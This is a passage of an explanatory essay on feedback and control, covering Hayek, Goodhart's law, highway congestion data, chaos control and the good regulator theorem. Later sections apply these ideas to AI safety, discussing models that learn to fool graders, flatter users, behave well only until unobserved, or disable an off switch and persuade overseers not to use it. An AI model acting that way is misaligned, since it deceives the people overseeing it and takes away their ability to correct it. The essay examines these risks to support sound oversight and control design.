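Wiener himself ridiculed the idea that markets regulate themselves. He pointed to booms and slumps and wrote that there was "no homeostasis whatever", homeostasis being the ability to keep internal conditions steady. Lewis reports the economist Ulrich Witt's objection that Hayek ignored positive feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. For example, when house prices rise, buyers who expect further rises hurry to buy, which pushes prices up again.

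Correction can also overshoot. During the Second World War, Wiener helped to design a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns that sometimes overcorrected and swung violently. Farmers who use last year's price to decide how much to plant can overcorrect too. If a price change of one euro alters what farmers plant by d tonnes and what customers buy by b tonnes, each year's distance from the settled price is −d/b times the previous year's. With d/b = 0.5, a price that starts 10 euros too high is 5 euros too low the next year and 2.50 too high the year after. With d/b = 1.2, it is 12 euros too low, then 14.40 too high, and the swings keep growing even though the farmers respond to every error.

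The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy argued that feedback explains how a system with a fixed structure stays steady, but not how the structure changes. Hayek accepted this further limit. For him, the structure is a society's laws and customs, and he wrote that a group may have to change its rules to survive when its surroundings change. He explained changes in rules by cultural evolution, in which groups with suitable rules outlast others.

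### Order and good order

Unlike a thermostat, which someone sets to a chosen temperature, a market has no overall goal that anyone chose. Its feedback tends to coordinate people's plans whether or not the plans are good. The claim that order can arise without a planner therefore doesn't imply that the order will benefit people.

The first claim has strong support. Languages have grammar that no committee designed, and people followed its rules long before anyone wrote them down. Most cities also get their food every day without an official arranging the deliveries.

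Hayek himself attaches conditions to the second claim. He writes that the pursuit of income "does not by itself insure" that the resulting order will be beneficial. People also need suitable morals and laws, and the laws have to make them bear the consequences of how they use their property. If a factory can fill its neighbours' houses with smoke and pay nothing, prices may coordinate its suppliers and customers well even though the smoke harms the neighbours.

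He argues mainly that a market under good rules benefits people because it uses far more knowledge than any planner could have. This is a good reason to expect efficient production, though prices reflect only what people are able to pay for. He also observes that societies with suitable rules prevailed over others, which is much weaker evidence because harmful practices can also last. The Atlantic slave trade, which had prices, contracts and insurers, lasted more than three centuries.

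### Three objections

Scheall objects that Hayek wrote mostly about missing data, when the theory may also be incomplete. He measures a prediction by how many possible events it rules out. A complete theory with all its data rules out every event but one. The same theory without data yields a pattern prediction, and a theory that also lacks some relevant variables yields only part of the pattern.

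In the wage example, suppose a town has a single large employer, which keeps wages low by hiring fewer people than it could use, because attracting one more worker would mean raising everybody's pay. A moderate minimum wage removes this reason to limit hiring, so employment can rise. The earlier equations leave out the employer's power over wages, so they would predict job losses even if an economist knew a, b, c and d exactly.

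Scheall intends this as an extension of Hayek's method, and cites Hayek's 1956 remark that almost any practical question needs several disciplines. A theory with gaps can still rule some events out. But Scheall says one possible gap is how far conditions can change before an order breaks down. A controller who doesn't know this may not notice that familiar rules are about to stop working.

Another objection is that pattern predictions are too loose to guide action. Hayek answered this in a 1955 article, which Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 2174* (2017) reproduces in part. He wrote that knowing there will be no water on a journey may be more important than most positive statements about what the traveller will find. This is right when the prediction rules out something the controller cares about. A pattern prediction helps less when a decision depends on the size of an effect, because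 a government may accept a minimum wage that eliminates 500 jobs and reject one that eliminates 500,000. In the lecture, Hayek says he prefers "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exact knowledge. But an economist can also estimate the number of lost jobs with a margin of error, which would be more useful to that government.

It is also doubtful whether the account extends from markets to government. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek classes government as an organisation, whose rules assign tasks to particular people for particular ends. A ministry usually sells nothing at a market price and cannot go bankrupt as a bakery can, so it lacks the corrections he relied on in markets. He does say that the head of any large organisation must rely partly on rules, because the staff know things the head does not. He also expected law to improve by slow, piecemeal experiment. Yet he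 called the product of modern democratic legislation "probably the most irrational and disorderly arrangement of affairs" that people had ever deliberately produced, so he can't have thought that lawmakers reliably correct their own mistakes.

His theory therefore covers what kind of rules governments should write, but not what keeps the people who write them within bounds. Governments and other institutions do have their own forms of feedback. Elections and court appeals are examples, and so are the villagers in Elinor Ostrom's studies who watch over shared pastures and the central banks that raise interest rates when inflation is too high. But these work differently from markets, through votes, arguments, penalties and official targets, so a market's success in correcting errors is not evidence that they will succeed too.

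## The view that adaptive systems push back against control

In Hayek's account, markets work because people adjust to prices and to one another. But people also adjust to attempts to govern them, which can make those attempts fail. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, applied this idea to AI in 2023. He argues that neural networks, the webs of simple computing units behind systems such as ChatGPT, are complex adaptive systems. He says that straightforward attempts to control such systems have unintended consequences.

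Steinhardt attributes the difficulty of controlling adaptive systems to two features. One is emergence, where the behaviour of the whole does not follow simply from that of the parts, so people struggle to foresee a failure or trace it to one component. The other is feedback between the parts, which can cancel or magnify an intervention. For example, if a city closes one street, drivers take the next one and the area stays as busy as before.

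Dan Hendrycks, a former doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab, was an early proponent of this approach to AI safety. Hendrycks (2024) warns in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* that interventions in complex systems often have side effects. The section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* gives the example of a university campus that banned single-use water bottles. People often forgot their reusable bottles, so they bought more sugary drinks, which also came in bottles.

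Engineers usually make systems safer by using reliable parts, dividing the system into modules so that faults don't spread, and adding spares. Steinhardt thinks these methods are not enough. A government can test a campaign message on many audiences and broadcast it reliably, but a counterculture may still form against it. Modules do not stay separate if their members keep adapting to each other, as the branches of the American government have done. Spare capacity can also work against a controller, as in the closed street example.

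One reader objected that Steinhardt never asks how much worse the American government would have been without separate branches. The objection is fair, because a safeguard that sometimes fails may still prevent most of the harm.

### Goals that nobody chose

Steinhardt also argues that a system can pursue goals that none of its members has. Individual ants follow simple rules, but the colony finds food and defends its nest. In a company that promotes managers for launching products, each manager may launch one and then abandon it, even though this harms the company. He thinks self-preservation and growth are especially common goals of this kind. Selection explains part of this, since organisations that did little to preserve themselves are less likely to still exist.

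Steinhardt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, stayed close to 1 for parts of the pandemic because people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when cases fell. He says this made many policies surprisingly ineffective.

Whether a control is "ineffectual" depends on its target, as a simple epidemic model shows. Suppose the reproduction number R would be R₀ if people did not react to cases, and that their caution lowers it to R₀/(1 + kI) when there are I cases, where k measures how strongly they react. Ignoring immunity, cases stop changing when R = 1, which happens at I = (R₀ − 1)/k. If masks lower R₀ from 2 to 1.6, people relax and R returns to 1, but the number of cases settles 40% lower. A health ministry would therefore see no lasting change if its target were R, but good progress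 if its target were the number of cases.

### Regularities that change when someone uses them

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law.

*Complex Systems for AI Safety* gives a good example of Goodhart's law, though without naming it. Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors to encourage marriage, but exempted any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down. Normally, a refusal is good evidence that a man has tried to marry. Once a refusal also saved money, bachelors began paying women to say they had turned them down. Suppose the tax was 100 pesos and a woman would say this for 20. A man would then save 80 pesos by paying her. Doubling the tax would raise his savings to 180 pesos, so a harsher policy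 would have given men more reason to cheat as well as more reason to marry.

In a related argument, known as the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so forecasts based on data collected under one policy can mislead a government considering another. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If everybody expects 2% inflation, unemployment will be 3% in years when inflation reaches 6%. A government that notices this and aims for 6% every year will get 3% unemployment only until people expect 6%. Unemployment will then return to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%.

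Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. He did not conclude that policy is futile. In the example, an economist who knew how expectations affect unemployment could have predicted the government's disappointment. Many regularities also hold when people rely on them. Mercury expands when it gets warmer whether or not it is used in a thermostat, because it does not respond to incentives.

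### New roads and traffic

Steinhardt's first example is a city that builds highways to relieve congestion and ends up with worse congestion than before. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured this effect in 228 metropolitan areas of the United States, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. For each area they compared the lane-kilometres of interstate highway, R, with the vehicle-kilometres that people drove on them, Q. (This R has nothing to do with the reproduction number.) They estimated ρ in the equation

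ln Q = a + ρ ln R + effects of population, geography and other characteristics

When the amount of road, R, increases by 1%, driving increases by about ρ%, so traffic per lane is proportional to R^(ρ − 1). If ρ is 0, the same traffic spreads over more lanes, as planners hope, but if ρ is 1, traffic per lane doesn't change.

Comparing areas with each other gave an estimate of 0.86, and comparing changes within areas over ten years gave 1.00. But governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or in declining cities that they want to help, and either would distort these figures. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for influences on the location of highways that were unrelated to recent traffic. They used the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898, and a 1947 highway plan meant to connect the cities of the time and serve national defence. Modern highways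 often follow these routes. Using only the differences in road supply that the old routes predict, they estimated ρ at 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11. This, their preferred estimate, assumes that among areas with similar populations and geography, the old routes affect today's traffic only through the highways.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.25. After a 10% expansion, traffic per lane could therefore be anywhere from about 2% lower to 2% higher. This supports the claim that new highways bring little relief, but not Steinhardt's stronger claim that they make congestion worse.

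Duranton and Turner also estimated where the additional traffic comes from:

| Source | Share of the additional traffic |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| Households driving more | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other roads | 0–10% |

The upper figures add up to 99% and the lower ones to 33%, so these sources account for the whole increase only if each is near the top of its range.

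Later studies mostly agree about the size of the effect. *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2021) found that new highways did not solve congestion in 545 European cities either. *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?* (Amedi, 2026) cites similar results from Japan and China, but a smaller effect from highway widening in the Netherlands. Most of these studies measure traffic volume because long records of travel speeds do not exist, so they provide only indirect evidence about delays.

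Amedi also discusses an objection by the economist Alex Anas, who argues that ρ cannot be as high as 1 because faster roads persuade people to travel more, but not by enough to fill all the new space. Amedi replies that this is true only where everyone who might drive already has a car. Elsewhere, faster roads persuade more households to buy one, until driving is as slow as it was before. In Israeli records, Amedi found that new road capacity had no effect on car use in rural areas but a large effect in cities, mostly because young families with low to middle incomes bought a second car. The United States had 658 vehicles per 1,000 people in 1983 and 913 in 2023, so Amedi expects that new roads there would now relieve some congestion. Nobody has confirmed this with recent American data, but Amedi's argument suggests that an adaptive system's resistance to control can run out.

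The response to new roads is regular enough for planners to use. A planner who knows that ρ is close to 1 can predict that a new highway will not shorten the rush hour, but that more people and goods will travel, which may be reason enough to build it. Duranton and Turner conclude that charging drivers for using busy roads is the main remaining way to reduce congestion, since a charge deters the people an emptier road would attract. Garcia-López and colleagues found that highway expansion attracted considerably less new traffic in cities with road pricing. Most European tolls exist to pay for roads rather than to manage traffic, so this finding is encouraging but indirect evidence for congestion charges.

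### Is the argument circular?

The reader who defended separate branches of government also called Steinhardt's thesis partly circular, because if "complex" means hard to understand, it is no surprise that complex systems are hard to control. Some definitions are open to this objection. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who called a system complex if inferring the properties of the whole from its parts is "not a trivial matter". Steinhardt's definition, many interacting components that adapt to their environment, does not include difficulty, so his thesis is not true by definition. But he supports it with a list of failures, and it is easy to list successes too. For example, when governments banned lead in petrol, oil companies and carmakers adapted, and the lead in people's blood fell.

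The reader's other main objection is that the examples stop after one attempt, whereas a controller who keeps trying can learn from each failure. *Online Control in Population Dynamics* (2024) gives some mathematical support for this. It presents a controller that adjusts its policy as it goes, for use on simplified models of evolving populations. The guarantee limits the controller's "regret", which is how much worse it does than the best policy from a given class, chosen with hindsight. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as is common for such guarantees, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of what it was after 100. However, the best policy in the class may be poor, and the guarantee applies only to populations that behave like the model.

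Repetition also helps less when the system learns as quickly as the controller. Argentina could have demanded a sworn statement from the woman, for example, but bachelors could then have paid her more to sign one. And a controller can learn only from failures it survives, so Steinhardt's argument is strongest when the controller might not survive the first serious failure.

### Whether neural networks belong in this class

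Unlike drivers and bachelors, an artificial neuron has no aims of its own and only combines its inputs and applies a fixed function. Steinhardt discusses this difference himself. He notes that networks often learn several copies of one function, which makes them harder to analyse, and that larger networks behave in ways smaller ones do not. Researchers did not notice some of these behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, until they ran large automated tests.

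He also suggests that groups of neurons could act as agents even if single neurons do not. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of a person's brain seems to produce excuses for continuing the compulsion. The comparison makes such groups conceivable in artificial networks, but it is no reason to think that training will produce them.

His other suggestion is more convincing because it requires no assumptions about neurons. A deployed network is part of a larger system of users, companies and other software, and that system certainly adapts. Users look for prompts that get around a developer's safeguards. If many people write with the same assistant, its style may become common and then enter the training data of later models. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) also describes the society around AI as a complex adaptive system, and argues that developers tend not to consider it.

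The philosopher James Ladyman and the complexity scientist Karoline Wiesner propose a more formal test. A complex system needs many interacting parts, no central control over each part, an inflow from outside, and feedback. It must also have at least one typical result of these, such as still working after it loses some parts. A neural network seems to pass during training. The training method changes the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j in proportion to aᵢδⱼ, where aᵢ is the signal i sent forward and δⱼ is the error signal sent back to j. Each connection therefore changes according to local signals, and those changes affect the signals it carries later.

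But a system can pass this test without resisting control. Training changes the connections to reduce the measured error, so trainers usually have considerable control over that error. Their problem more closely resembles Goodhart's law, in that a network may reduce the error in a way they did not want, for instance by learning to impress the people who grade its answers. Developers usually stop changing the connections after training, so from then on only the users adapt. Steinhardt conceded in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in neural networks, though he expected them to appear.

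### Steinhardt's advice

Steinhardt draws six recommendations from other adaptive systems. The first is to avoid gradual incentives towards bad behaviour. Low doses of antibiotics let some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. Similarly, a model that starts with careless human graders may learn to fool them, then improve its deception a little each time the graders improve. If the graders are good from the start, fooling them requires a large jump that training may never produce. Another reader replied that no oversight will be good once a model is much more capable than its overseers. That would limit how long the method works, but it is a reason to start early, while the overseers still have the advantage.

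He also thinks people should avoid building some systems, or require a strong justification first. Biologists already treat some self-replicating and fast-evolving organisms this way, because a mistake with one can keep spreading after the organism's makers notice it.

Steinhardt's third recommendation is to use a diversity of models. Companies deploy many copies of the same model, and copies tend to fail together. Different models could also check one another, since a harmful goal in one might be absent from the rest. Steinhardt acknowledges Hendrycks's 2023 concern that competition among AI systems with different goals may favour those best at gaining power or resources.

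The fourth is to avoid runaway feedback, particularly when an AI improves its own abilities or its goals shift quickly. A small difference in the strength of the feedback can determine whether the changes level off or keep growing. If every 1% improvement makes a further 0.9% possible, the improvements add up to about 10% and then stop. If it makes a further 1.1% possible, they never stop, and the people in charge have less and less time to correct anything.

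Steinhardt's fifth recommendation, to grow large safe systems from small safe ones, comes from John Gall, who wrote a book in the 1970s about how systems fail. Steinhardt doubts that developers can repair an unsafe model with a little training at the end. He would train models from early on to accept being shut down and to report their own doubtful actions. He would also postpone training them to use tools, because they might learn goals that involve changing the outside world. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* agrees that growing a small system is more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch, but warns that new behaviour can "switch on" as a system grows. Developers would therefore have to test again at every size.

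Finally, Steinhardt wants models to have limited aims. Regulators limit how much risk a bank may take so that one bad bank cannot do too much damage, and trainers could similarly teach a model to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. He hopes that a model that learns to stop in many tasks will learn to have limited aims in general. But it might learn to stop only in tasks that resemble its training, just as the robot might have learned to like red floors.

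## Does control require prediction? Results from control theory

Steinhardt's cities, companies and epidemics are too messy for anyone to calculate how much their controllers needed to know. Control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to steer a system with chosen inputs, mostly deals with simpler systems, where this can be calculated. A controller can hold some systems steady indefinitely even though nobody can forecast them for long. It only needs a forecast that covers the time its corrections take to work.

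### Holding a chaotic system still

In the insect model, a population of x this year becomes rx(1 − x) next year. With r = 3.78, the population has an unstable fixed point at x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7355, where it stays the same from year to year. Close to this point, each year multiplies any deviation by the slope of the curve, 2 − r = −1.78, so a population slightly above the fixed point will be about 1.78 times as far below it a year later. An error of one millionth reaches order one in about 24 years, because 1.78²⁴ is roughly a million, so even someone who measured the population to the nearest millionth could not forecast it thirty years ahead.

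In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke of the University of Maryland published a way to control such systems with small adjustments. Suppose a biologist can change r a little each year by varying the food supply. She waits until the population happens to come near 0.7355 and measures its deviation, d. She then chooses a change in r, written Δr, to cancel next year's deviation. Near the fixed point,

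next year's deviation ≈ −1.78d + 0.195Δr

where 0.195 is the value of x(1 − x) at the fixed point. The right-hand side is zero when Δr ≈ 9.15d. (Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, print the rule with a minus sign, which would make the deviation larger in this example because the slope is negative.)

If the population is 0.01 too high and she does nothing, it will be about 0.018 too low next year. If she raises r by 0.0915 for one year, it will be 0.0008 too low. This error remains because the formula leaves out squares of the deviation, but a second correction reduces it to about 0.000005.

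If r can change by at most 0.1, she can cancel deviations of up to about 0.011. Left alone, the population varies between about 0.20 and 0.945, so she may have to wait tens of years before the deviation is that small. After that, she can hold the population there for as long as she keeps measuring.

Her measurements don't need to be very accurate. If her count can be off by 0.001, a forecast based on it fails after about 12 years, but counting every year with the same accuracy lets her keep the population within about 0.002 of the fixed point indefinitely. She also needs only a rough idea of how the system responds. Small deviations still shrink with any multiplier between about 4.0 and 14.3, so instead of 9.15 she could use a value 50% too low or too high.

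Because the method uses small changes, it can stabilise only behaviour the system is already capable of. To hold the population at 0.5, the biologist would have to lower r to 2, which would be a large change to the environment.

Physicists soon tried the method on real systems. William Ditto and colleagues at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center slightly adjusted an oscillating field to steady a magnetic ribbon that was buckling chaotically in it. In 1992, Rajarshi Roy's group used a variant to steady a chaotic laser, and Alan Garfinkel's group used well-timed electric pulses to make rabbit heart tissue beat more regularly. The ribbon and heart experimenters did not have exact equations for their systems, so they estimated what they needed from recordings. The heart experiment doesn't prove that the irregular beating was chaotic, because similar corrections can steady a system that is merely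 noisy.

### How much a controller has to find out

The biologist could not do this without measuring. Every value of r within her range stretches small deviations near the fixed point, so changing r blindly would only add to the disorder. Touchette and Lloyd work out how much measurement can achieve. They describe uncertainty about the state of a system by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has an entropy of zero. Their bound is

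ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X;C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves with feedback. The right side is the sum of the largest reduction possible without measuring and the mutual information I(X;C), which is the number of bits of information that the controller C has about the state X. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

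For example, suppose a fair coin has been tossed and hidden under a cup, and the controller may only turn it over or leave it. If the controller can't see the coin, neither action makes heads more likely. A controller that sees the coin learns one bit and can always end with heads. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. The controller can then get heads 90% of the time, which reduces the coin's entropy by the same 0.53 bits.

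The other term in the bound is just as important. A controller that can swap the coin for a two-headed one doesn't need to look. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the hand brake as an example of a control that works without information about the system's state. A strong enough control action can therefore make both measurement and forecasting unnecessary.

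Low entropy is necessary for close control but not sufficient, as Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge. For example, a heater that is stuck on may keep a room at a steady 40 degrees, well above the intended temperature.

For a system that has to be corrected repeatedly, the data-rate theorem gives the minimum flow of information. Engineers describe small deviations as a combination of modes, each of which grows or shrinks by a factor λ at every step. As Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, explain, stabilising a linear system requires at least

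R = Σ log₂|λ| bits per step

where the sum includes only the unstable modes, those with |λ| above 1. A similar result holds for nonlinear systems near an equilibrium. In the insect example, R is log₂ 1.78, or about 0.83 bits a year.

Suppose the biologist knows only that the deviation is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range 0.02 wide. She asks whether the population is above 0.7355, and the yes-or-no answer halves the range to 0.01. Over the next year the range grows by a factor of 1.78, to 0.0178, and she can centre it on the fixed point by her choice of Δr. The range is still narrower than when she started, so one answer a year is enough to keep the deviation within the original range. In theory, even five answers every six years would just suffice, because 2⁵ is 32 and 1.78⁶ is about 31.8.

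According to *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy* (Hagihara and Nair, 2012), control is possible if the feedback carries information faster than the system generates it. A system's size does not matter by itself. By this measure, a factory with ten thousand machines that settle down without help and one that runs out of control if left alone needs no more feedback than the unstable machine would on its own. The measure only gives the minimum rate of communication, however, and finding the unstable machine might still be hard.

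### Delay and noise

These calculations assume that the controller can act on a measurement immediately. If the biologist receives each count a year late but applies the same formula to it, the deviation in year n + 1 is −1.78 times the deviation in year n plus 1.78 times the deviation in year n − 1. Small errors eventually grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, compared with 1.78 if she did nothing.

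She can fix this by estimating the present population from last year's count and the change she made to r last year. But this estimate is a forecast, and it multiplies her measurement error by 1.78 for every year of delay. With an error of 0.001 in the count, the remaining deviation can reach 0.0018 with no delay, 0.0032 with a one-year delay, and 0.01 with a three-year delay. The last figure is close to the largest deviation she can cancel. So control does require prediction, over a period at least as long as the delay, and instability increases the error with each extra step of that prediction.

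Balancing a stick on one's palm is a more familiar example. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, derive the equation for a stick of length L with its weight at the top. The top accelerates sideways at (g/L)(x − u), where x is the horizontal position of the top, u is the position of the hand and g is gravitational acceleration. If the hand stays still, a small lean eventually grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every √(L/g) seconds, which is 0.32 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.10 seconds for a ten-centimetre one. In the roughly 0.2 seconds a person takes to react, the long stick's lean nearly doubles and the short one's grows about sevenfold, so a broom is easier to balance than a pencil.

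Delay also affects the data-rate theorem. Kawan and Delvenne assume that messages arrive without delay and note that their bounds are not tight otherwise. With delay, a controller that receives exactly the minimum amount of data may fail.

Early warning can reduce the delay. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow in a blast of icy air. Nerves in the skin detect the cold air, and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood cools. They consider this better than responding only after the blood has cooled, because correcting errors afterwards always leaves some variation. Foresight is therefore valuable even where feedback alone would keep a system within its target set.

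Noise limits control in a different way. If random events shift the insect population by up to 0.01 each year, the biologist can cancel each shift the following year. If a storm shifts it by 0.04, even the largest change in r is too small to cancel the shift, and the deviation grows to about 0.05 the next year. She must then wait for the population to return close to the target before she can control it again. Touchette and Lloyd show that control is perfect only if the final state is statistically independent of all noise. Few controllers achieve this, but they don't need to if the target is a range of states rather than a single one.

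### Requisite variety

The insects can deviate in only two directions, too many or too few. Many systems go wrong in ways that need quite different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, dealt with this in his law of requisite variety. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, illustrate the law with a driver who wants to stay safe. A version of their example might look like this:

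| What happens | Brake briefly | Turn on wipers | Turn on headlights | Leave the car parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out | safe | pedestrian hit | pedestrian hit | safe |
| Heavy rain starts | rain hides the road | safe | rain hides the road | safe |
| Night falls | darkness hides the road | darkness hides the road | safe | safe |

Variety is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different possibilities. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, the law is

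V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

The number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A driver with brakes and wipers but no headlights has two responses to three disturbances, so at least two outcomes are possible, and one of them is bad.

This form of the law assumes that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. That is true of the brakes, wipers and headlights, but not of leaving the car parked, which is safe in all three cases, although it prevents the trip. A controller with few responses can therefore succeed if one of them works against many disturbances.

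The law also does not require a separate response to every event. Pedestrians differ in many ways, but a driver brakes for all of them. The number of responses needed depends on how many disturbances need different treatment, which may be far fewer than the number of possible events.

The right responses are no use to a driver who can't tell which one to choose. Girolami and colleagues show that, if the disturbances have known probabilities, the entropy of the outcome is at least the entropy of the disturbance minus the mutual information between disturbance and response. If a driver picks switches at random, the choices carry no information about the disturbance, so having more switches doesn't help. This bound is closely related to Touchette and Lloyd's.

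### Must a controller be a model?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took the good regulator theorem to mean that a controller must contain a model as complex as the system it controls. Conant and Ashby's title suggests something similar, but their theorem is much weaker.

Conant and Ashby consider a system whose state S varies with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that chooses a response R. Together, S and R determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, and prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S.

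The proof starts with the assumption that an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and that two of these lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy of the outcomes. For example, if the probabilities of two outcomes changed from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already minimizes this entropy. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it could always use one of them without changing the outcome.

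Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses depend on the state of the system. But the responses need not depend on much of that state. A smoke alarm that turns on the sprinklers has only two responses, however complicated the building is, and even a regulator that always gives the same response counts as a model. The theorem sets no minimum complexity for the regulator and, if anything, sets a maximum, since the simplest optimal regulator never needs more responses than the system has states.

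John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the original title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the state perfectly. He then gives four conditions under which a regulator really would have to contain a model:

1. It has to make the best possible decisions.
2. It receives some information early and has to remember it until later.
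3. It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. Later information can set it so many different tasks that any difference in what it believes about the system would matter for at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the regulator stores the equivalent of the probabilities it should assign to each possible state. Similarly, a nurse writing notes for the next shift has to record anything that might matter if she does not know what will go wrong. But if the next nurse only has to call a doctor when the patient's temperature passes 39 degrees, that nurse needs hardly any notes.

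A post from January 2025, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the original result to regulators that observe only part of the system. It also stresses that the theorem describes a regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. One commenter objected that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modelling anything.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if a device keeps a system within a target set, an observer can always interpret the device as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be like a detective's, which change with every clue, but they may also be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator, and its only "belief", that the door is in one of the positions where a doorstop works, never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant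 and Ashby's advice that designing a regulator should always begin with building a model.

Some researchers still read the theorem in its strong form, as in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025). But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in practice. Neither the original theorem nor the newer versions show that a controller must be as complex as the AI it controls. Wentworth's conditions do suggest that a controller with a very broad job, such as judging any plan an AI might propose, would need to know a great deal.

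### When the system can plan

The insect population is easy to control in several respects. The biologist knows roughly how it responds near the fixed point, she can count it, her changes to the food supply work, and the insects are not trying to defeat her. A system that plans may differ in each of these respects.

A planning system's response may depend on the controller. The slope of the insect curve is −1.78 whether or not anyone makes corrections, but a system that expects a correction may change its behaviour in advance, as people do in the Lucas critique. Conant and Ashby allow a system's statistics to change if they change slowly enough for the regulator to keep up. A controller can also re-estimate a planning system's response, provided the system does not change faster than the controller learns.

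Measurement is probably a bigger problem. Hagihara and Nair assume that some sequence of test inputs lets an observer work out the state of the system from its outputs. But if an honest AI and one that behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise act identically in every test, the observer can't tell them apart. In the coin example, a sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, but the sensor would supply none if the coin could make it wrong half the time.

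Hagihara and Nair also assume that, from any state, some inputs will bring the system into the target set. Insects cannot stop a biologist from changing their food supply, but an AI might disable its off switch or persuade someone not to use it. Whether it can do so depends on its access as well as its intelligence, so engineers can make the assumption more likely to hold by keeping the switch out of its reach.

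An opponent is sometimes no worse than bad luck. The biologist can cancel any sequence of yearly shifts of up to 0.01, even one chosen by an enemy who knows her method. But opponents look for situations the controller can't handle. A driver without headlights is in danger only at night, and an enemy who could choose the hour would make the driver travel at night every time. To be safe, the controller needs a response to everything the opponent can do, including things nobody has listed.

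A capable AI may also predict its controller. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof covers environments that the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments that the agent can only partly observe and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. If an AI's success depends on what its controller does, the controller is part of the environment the AI has to model. The controller would then need safeguards that still work when the AI knows about them, such as a switch it cannot reach or a password it does not have.

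## When an unreliable system is still worth using

People who ask an AI for a report or a program usually worry that the work may be wrong, which is a simpler problem than an AI that anticipates its controller. Unreliable work can still be useful to them if they can tell good results from bad and lose little by discarding the bad ones. A gold prospector can make a living under the same conditions, even if most of his pans hold only gravel.

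### Checking

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, costs a to make and costs c to check, and that the checker never makes a mistake. It takes 1/p attempts on average to get a success, so each success costs

(a + c)/p

If an AI writes a usable program one time in five, at €1 per attempt and €9 per check, a usable program costs €50 on average. A company that would otherwise pay a programmer €200 saves €150. Making the attempts free would lower the cost only to €45, because someone would still have to check five programs on average. Doubling the success rate instead would lower it to €25.

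Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts at a program are good, and a checker passes all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It accepts 20 good programs and 4 bad ones, so 83% of the programs it accepts are good. In general, the share of accepted programs that are good is p/(p + (1 − p)f), where p is the fraction of attempts that are good and f is the fraction of bad ones that pass. If only 2% of attempts are good, this share falls to 29% with the same checker.

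Whether 83% is enough depends on how much harm a bad program does. The company gets one bad program for every five good ones, so if each bad one costs L to fix, each good program costs €50 + L/5 in total. If L is more than €750, paying the programmer is cheaper, assuming the programmer's work is always good.

A check can also stop working. Kostakos points out in *Ignore the Writing* (2026) that reviewers of academic papers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. This was a quick and fairly good check when writing well took effort, but an AI can now produce competent prose for a bad paper as easily as for a good one. In the example, if f rose from 5% to 100%, the good share of accepted work would fall from 83% to 20%, the same as with no check.

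### Votes

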